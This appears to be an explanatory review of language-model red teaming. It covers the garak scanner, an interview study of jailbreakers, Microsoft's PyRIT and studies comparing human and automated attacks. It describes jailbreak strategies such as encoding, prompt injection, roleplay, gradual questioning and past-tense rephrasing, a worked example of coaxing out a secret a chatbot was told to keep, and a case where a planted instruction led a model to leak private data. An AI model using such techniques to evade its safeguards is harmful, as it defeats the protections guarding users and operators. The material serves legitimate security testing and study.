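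No independent test of the claim appears to exist. The news reports only repeat it and describe the product's features. A fair test would rebuild the original environment, including its flaws, inside OpenShell, run similar agents in it, and publish the rules along with the results. It would also need to show that the agents could still do the benchmark, since it is easy to build a sandbox that blocks all useful work.

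Nvidia has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells the chips Sentry needs and agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion. More than 100 organisations are working with the platform, including Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI, Google and Meta weren't among the partners Nvidia announced, and Boitano wouldn't comment on whether OpenAI or Anthropic planned to use the platform to monitor their training.

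## Interviews with human red teamers and what they add

Many of garak's jailbreak prompts began as something a person tried in a chat window and then shared. *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) studies how people come up with such attacks, through interviews with 28 people who attacked language models for work or for fun. Inie and Derczynski also worked on the garak paper.

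### How the study worked

The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The 28 interviewees included professional red teamers, academics, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The 2024 garak paper could cite the interviews because Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) had posted an early version of the study.

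Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a method from sociology for studying activities that nobody has yet described. Researchers label passages in the interviews, group the labels into categories, and build an explanation from the categories instead of starting with a hypothesis. They stop when new interviews no longer change the categories. The team derived 265 labels in 16 categories from 1,603 minutes of video. After the first interview, they began asking people to demonstrate an attack on screen.

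Interviews can show how practitioners work and reason, including habits that only one of them has, but not how many flaws each technique finds. Inie and colleagues mostly avoid counts for that reason. When asked whether any model could be made to misbehave, one interviewee couldn't think of a time his team had failed. He was speaking from memory, so his answer is better evidence of his confidence than of his team's success rate.

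The sample is also skewed, because the researchers drew it from people who discussed their attacks openly online, and only four of the twelve non-male practitioners they approached agreed to take part. One interviewee later joined the researchers and helped label other interviews, so the analysis isn't entirely an outsider's view.

### Five features of red teaming

The interviewees had no common name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering and four called it red teaming, while others preferred "alchemy" or "spellcasting". Inie and colleagues settled on red teaming because of five features:

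- It is limit-seeking. People look for the edge of what a model will do, especially things its creators didn't want.
- It is never malicious. The interviewees said they meant no harm, and many hoped to make models safer.
- It is manual. People write the prompts themselves and read the replies.
- It is a team effort. Even professionals built their collections of attacks from what strangers posted on Twitter.
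- It requires an alchemist's mindset. People mix things together without knowing why they work. One described his techniques as a "pile of powders and potions".

Two of these features partly reflect whom the researchers chose to study. Criminals rarely publish their methods or agree to interviews, so a study of open sharing would find little malice. The researchers also knew about automated attacks but were interested in manual ones, so the interviews don't show that red teaming has to be manual.

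Nvidia repeats the five features in its post on the study, but leaves "manual" out of its formal definition of red teaming. It defines the practice as the systematic testing of models, and systems that contain them, for vulnerabilities and risky behaviour, so a garak scan could qualify.

### Which techniques garak can repeat

Inie and colleagues sort the interviewees' techniques into twelve strategies across five groups. They count 35 techniques, but one appears under two strategies, so 34 are distinct.

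Suppose the company's chatbot has instructions to keep the surprise guest at the summer party a secret, and an employee wants the name.

| Group | Strategies | What the employee might do | Closest match in garak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encoding, prompt injection, stylizing | Ask in code, or in very formal English | Encoding and prompt injection probes, and buffs that paraphrase |
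| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation, Socratic questioning | Ask about the date, then the music, then the guest | GOAT, which can build up to a request |
| Possible worlds | Emulations, world building | Describe a world where nobody keeps secrets | GOAT's hypothetical scenarios |
| Fictionalizing | Switching genres, re-storying, roleplaying | Ask for a poem about the party | DAN and grandmother probes |
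| Stratagems | Scattershot, meta-prompting | Ask for a new reply ten times, or ask how to word the question | Several replies to each prompt |

Techniques are easiest to automate when the trick is entirely in the text, as with encoding. Asking the model for new replies is also easy to automate. One interviewee described people who generate a hundred replies, get twelve toxic ones and call the model 12% toxic, which amounts to calculating an attack success rate by hand.

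Socratic questioning, which tries to expose bias through apparently neutral questions, can be only partly automated. One interviewee suggested a spreadsheet with methods of attack along one side and attributes such as race or age along the other. A program could easily fill in every cell, but judging the replies is harder. Brokman and colleagues found that garak's margin of error was largest in the bias category.

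The hardest part of red teaming to automate is the judgement people use during a conversation. According to Nvidia, a red teamer who senses that a model is about to refuse may back off or start a new chat. If the model seems close to complying, the red teamer keeps pushing with small changes. GOAT imitates this, but only with the seven techniques its developers listed in advance.

### From a discovery to a probe

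If the employee's poem request works once, it reveals a weakness. To turn it into a test, somebody has to save the exact wording, decide what counts as success and write or choose a detector. Most interviewees kept no organised record of their prompts or the replies, though many thought they should.

Derczynski and colleagues designed garak so that adding an attack takes only a small piece of Python code. The company could add the poem request as a probe and check every month whether its chatbot still gives away the guest. But the probe wouldn't show whether asking for a play or a crossword clue would also work, and running it more often wouldn't produce the idea of trying them.

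Interviewees also saw attacks stop working from week to week, and many of their techniques no longer worked on the most popular models by the time the study appeared. Inie and colleagues found that specific techniques go out of date sooner than the strategies behind them.

Nvidia both looks for new failures and repeatedly tests for known ones. Its human red teamers' findings can postpone a release. They may also consider how much effort a failure took, since a harmful reply to a single sentence is often more worrying than one that took long manipulation. Because different flaws require different people to judge the damage, Nvidia assigns security findings to people with a traditional security background and wants ethics or legal specialists to help with content.

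When someone finds a new attack, Nvidia advises telling the model's owner first, so the owner has a chance to fix it. Reusing the attack in garak then saves scarce experts from rediscovering the same flaw in every model. But Nvidia doesn't report how many of garak's probes began with its own red team, so it's hard to tell how much this process has contributed to the tool.

### Microsoft's division of labour

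Microsoft's red team also combines manual testing with automation. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 of the team's operations between 2021 and October 2024. There were too many products to test entirely by hand, so the team built PyRIT, which generates variations of prompts, runs attacks and scores replies. The team can also run an attack many times to estimate how often a model fails.

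People still choose which risks matter, design attacks on whole systems and define new kinds of harm. Model judges work well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. The team found them less reliable in medicine and cybersecurity, and sometimes had to bring in specialists. The team is also working with psychologists and doctors on how to test chatbots that talk to people in distress.

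One operation shows how people and software can divide the work. To test an image generator for gender bias, the team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their sex. The team then generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the people in them by hand. A program can handle the repetition, but a person had to suspect that the generator would usually depict the secretary as a woman.

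Other findings would be hard to make with a scanner that only reads replies. In one case, the team used handwritten prompts to learn the names of an application's internal functions, planted an instruction that made the model write a script to run them, and extracted private data. In another, an outdated video-processing component let an attacker reach internal resources through a malicious video file.

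Bullwinkel and colleagues also test for harm to users who aren't attacking the model. They think a harmful reply is probably worse if an ordinary user gets it by accident than if an attacker had to work for it. A scan made up of jailbreaks would not show that difference.

The account comes from experienced testers, but it doesn't give the number of flaws that people and PyRIT each found, so it supports the division of labour only as a working practice.

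Newer tools automate more of the work. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an agent that ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, without human-written code. Its developers report a success rate of about 85%, but they still expect people to decide what to probe. People also need to check the agent's findings, 232 of which it classified as critical.

### Criticism of red teaming

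Human red teaming has problems of its own. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming should cover, who should do it or what to report.

The organisers published examples of harmful output from only three of the six exercises. Some testers with little time kept attacking the same weakness because it was easy. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". They still thought red teaming was worth doing, because each exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

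The survey also found that the papers focused heavily on content. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with risks that people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that the researchers considered unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information.

Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions for future red-teaming exercises. A reader can find answers to some of them in a garak report, such as which methods the testers used and whether someone else could repeat the test. The company has to answer others, such as how much risk it will accept and who is responsible for fixing any problems found.

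A year later, Bullwinkel and colleagues responded to such doubts with a common format for describing a finding, which covers the system, the attacker, the method, the weakness and the impact. They left open how the field should standardise its practices. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) also criticised the lack of a standard definition of success in red teaming.

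### People and programs on the same targets

The largest direct comparison favours automation. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges hosted by their company, Dreadnode. In a typical challenge, a language model guards a secret that the user has to extract. The platform verifies each solution, so the results don't depend on unreliable detectors.

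| Method | Share of challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Manual only | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 69.5% |
| Automation only | 76.9% |
| Automation and manual work | 63.1% |

Much of automation's advantage may come from persistence. Automated sessions averaged about 473 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones. One program got data from a hidden database table on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have stopped. In another challenge, a person succeeded in only twelve attempts by presenting the request as a riddle.

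Users also chose their own methods, and only about 5% used automation. Those users may have been more skilled or more determined, so the 22-point gap doesn't measure what automation would add for an average tester. Manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6, but users' choices also skew this comparison, since few people would write a program for a puzzle they could solve in a minute.

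The main limitation of these results as evidence about garak is that each challenge came with a goal. The results show that programs are good at searching for a way to cause a known kind of failure, but not whether they are good at noticing a kind nobody had asked about.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) made a second comparison between people and fixed prompts in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and ran a contest with more than 500 participants. The participants succeeded in every scenario, while the static attack succeeded in none. A crowd has an advantage over a single tester, because 500 people can try many more ideas.

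Automated attacks that adapted to each defence also did well, with success rates above 90% against most of the twelve. One defence marks trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it. Static attacks beat it as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The ability to adapt therefore seems to matter more than whether the attacker is a person. A default garak scan uses mostly fixed prompts, so it resembles the static attacks more than the adaptive ones.

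A third study used a more open task, although its target was a university network rather than a language model. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that the best AI agent found nine valid vulnerabilities and outperformed nine of ten professionals. Most of the other agents did worse than most of the professionals, and agents generally raised more false alarms.

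Human red teamers and AI agents are hard to compare fairly because they usually get different instructions. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), instructions for people tend to be long and specific to a field, while those for agents target harm in general. For example, a person might be told to look for dangerous medical advice, and an agent to look for anything harmful.

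People and programs also find different attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often miss unnatural inputs that automated searches discover. Automated methods don't naturally produce some attacks that people have invented, such as putting a forbidden request in the past tense or splitting it into pieces. These tricks work on many models, so they are good candidates for garak probes.
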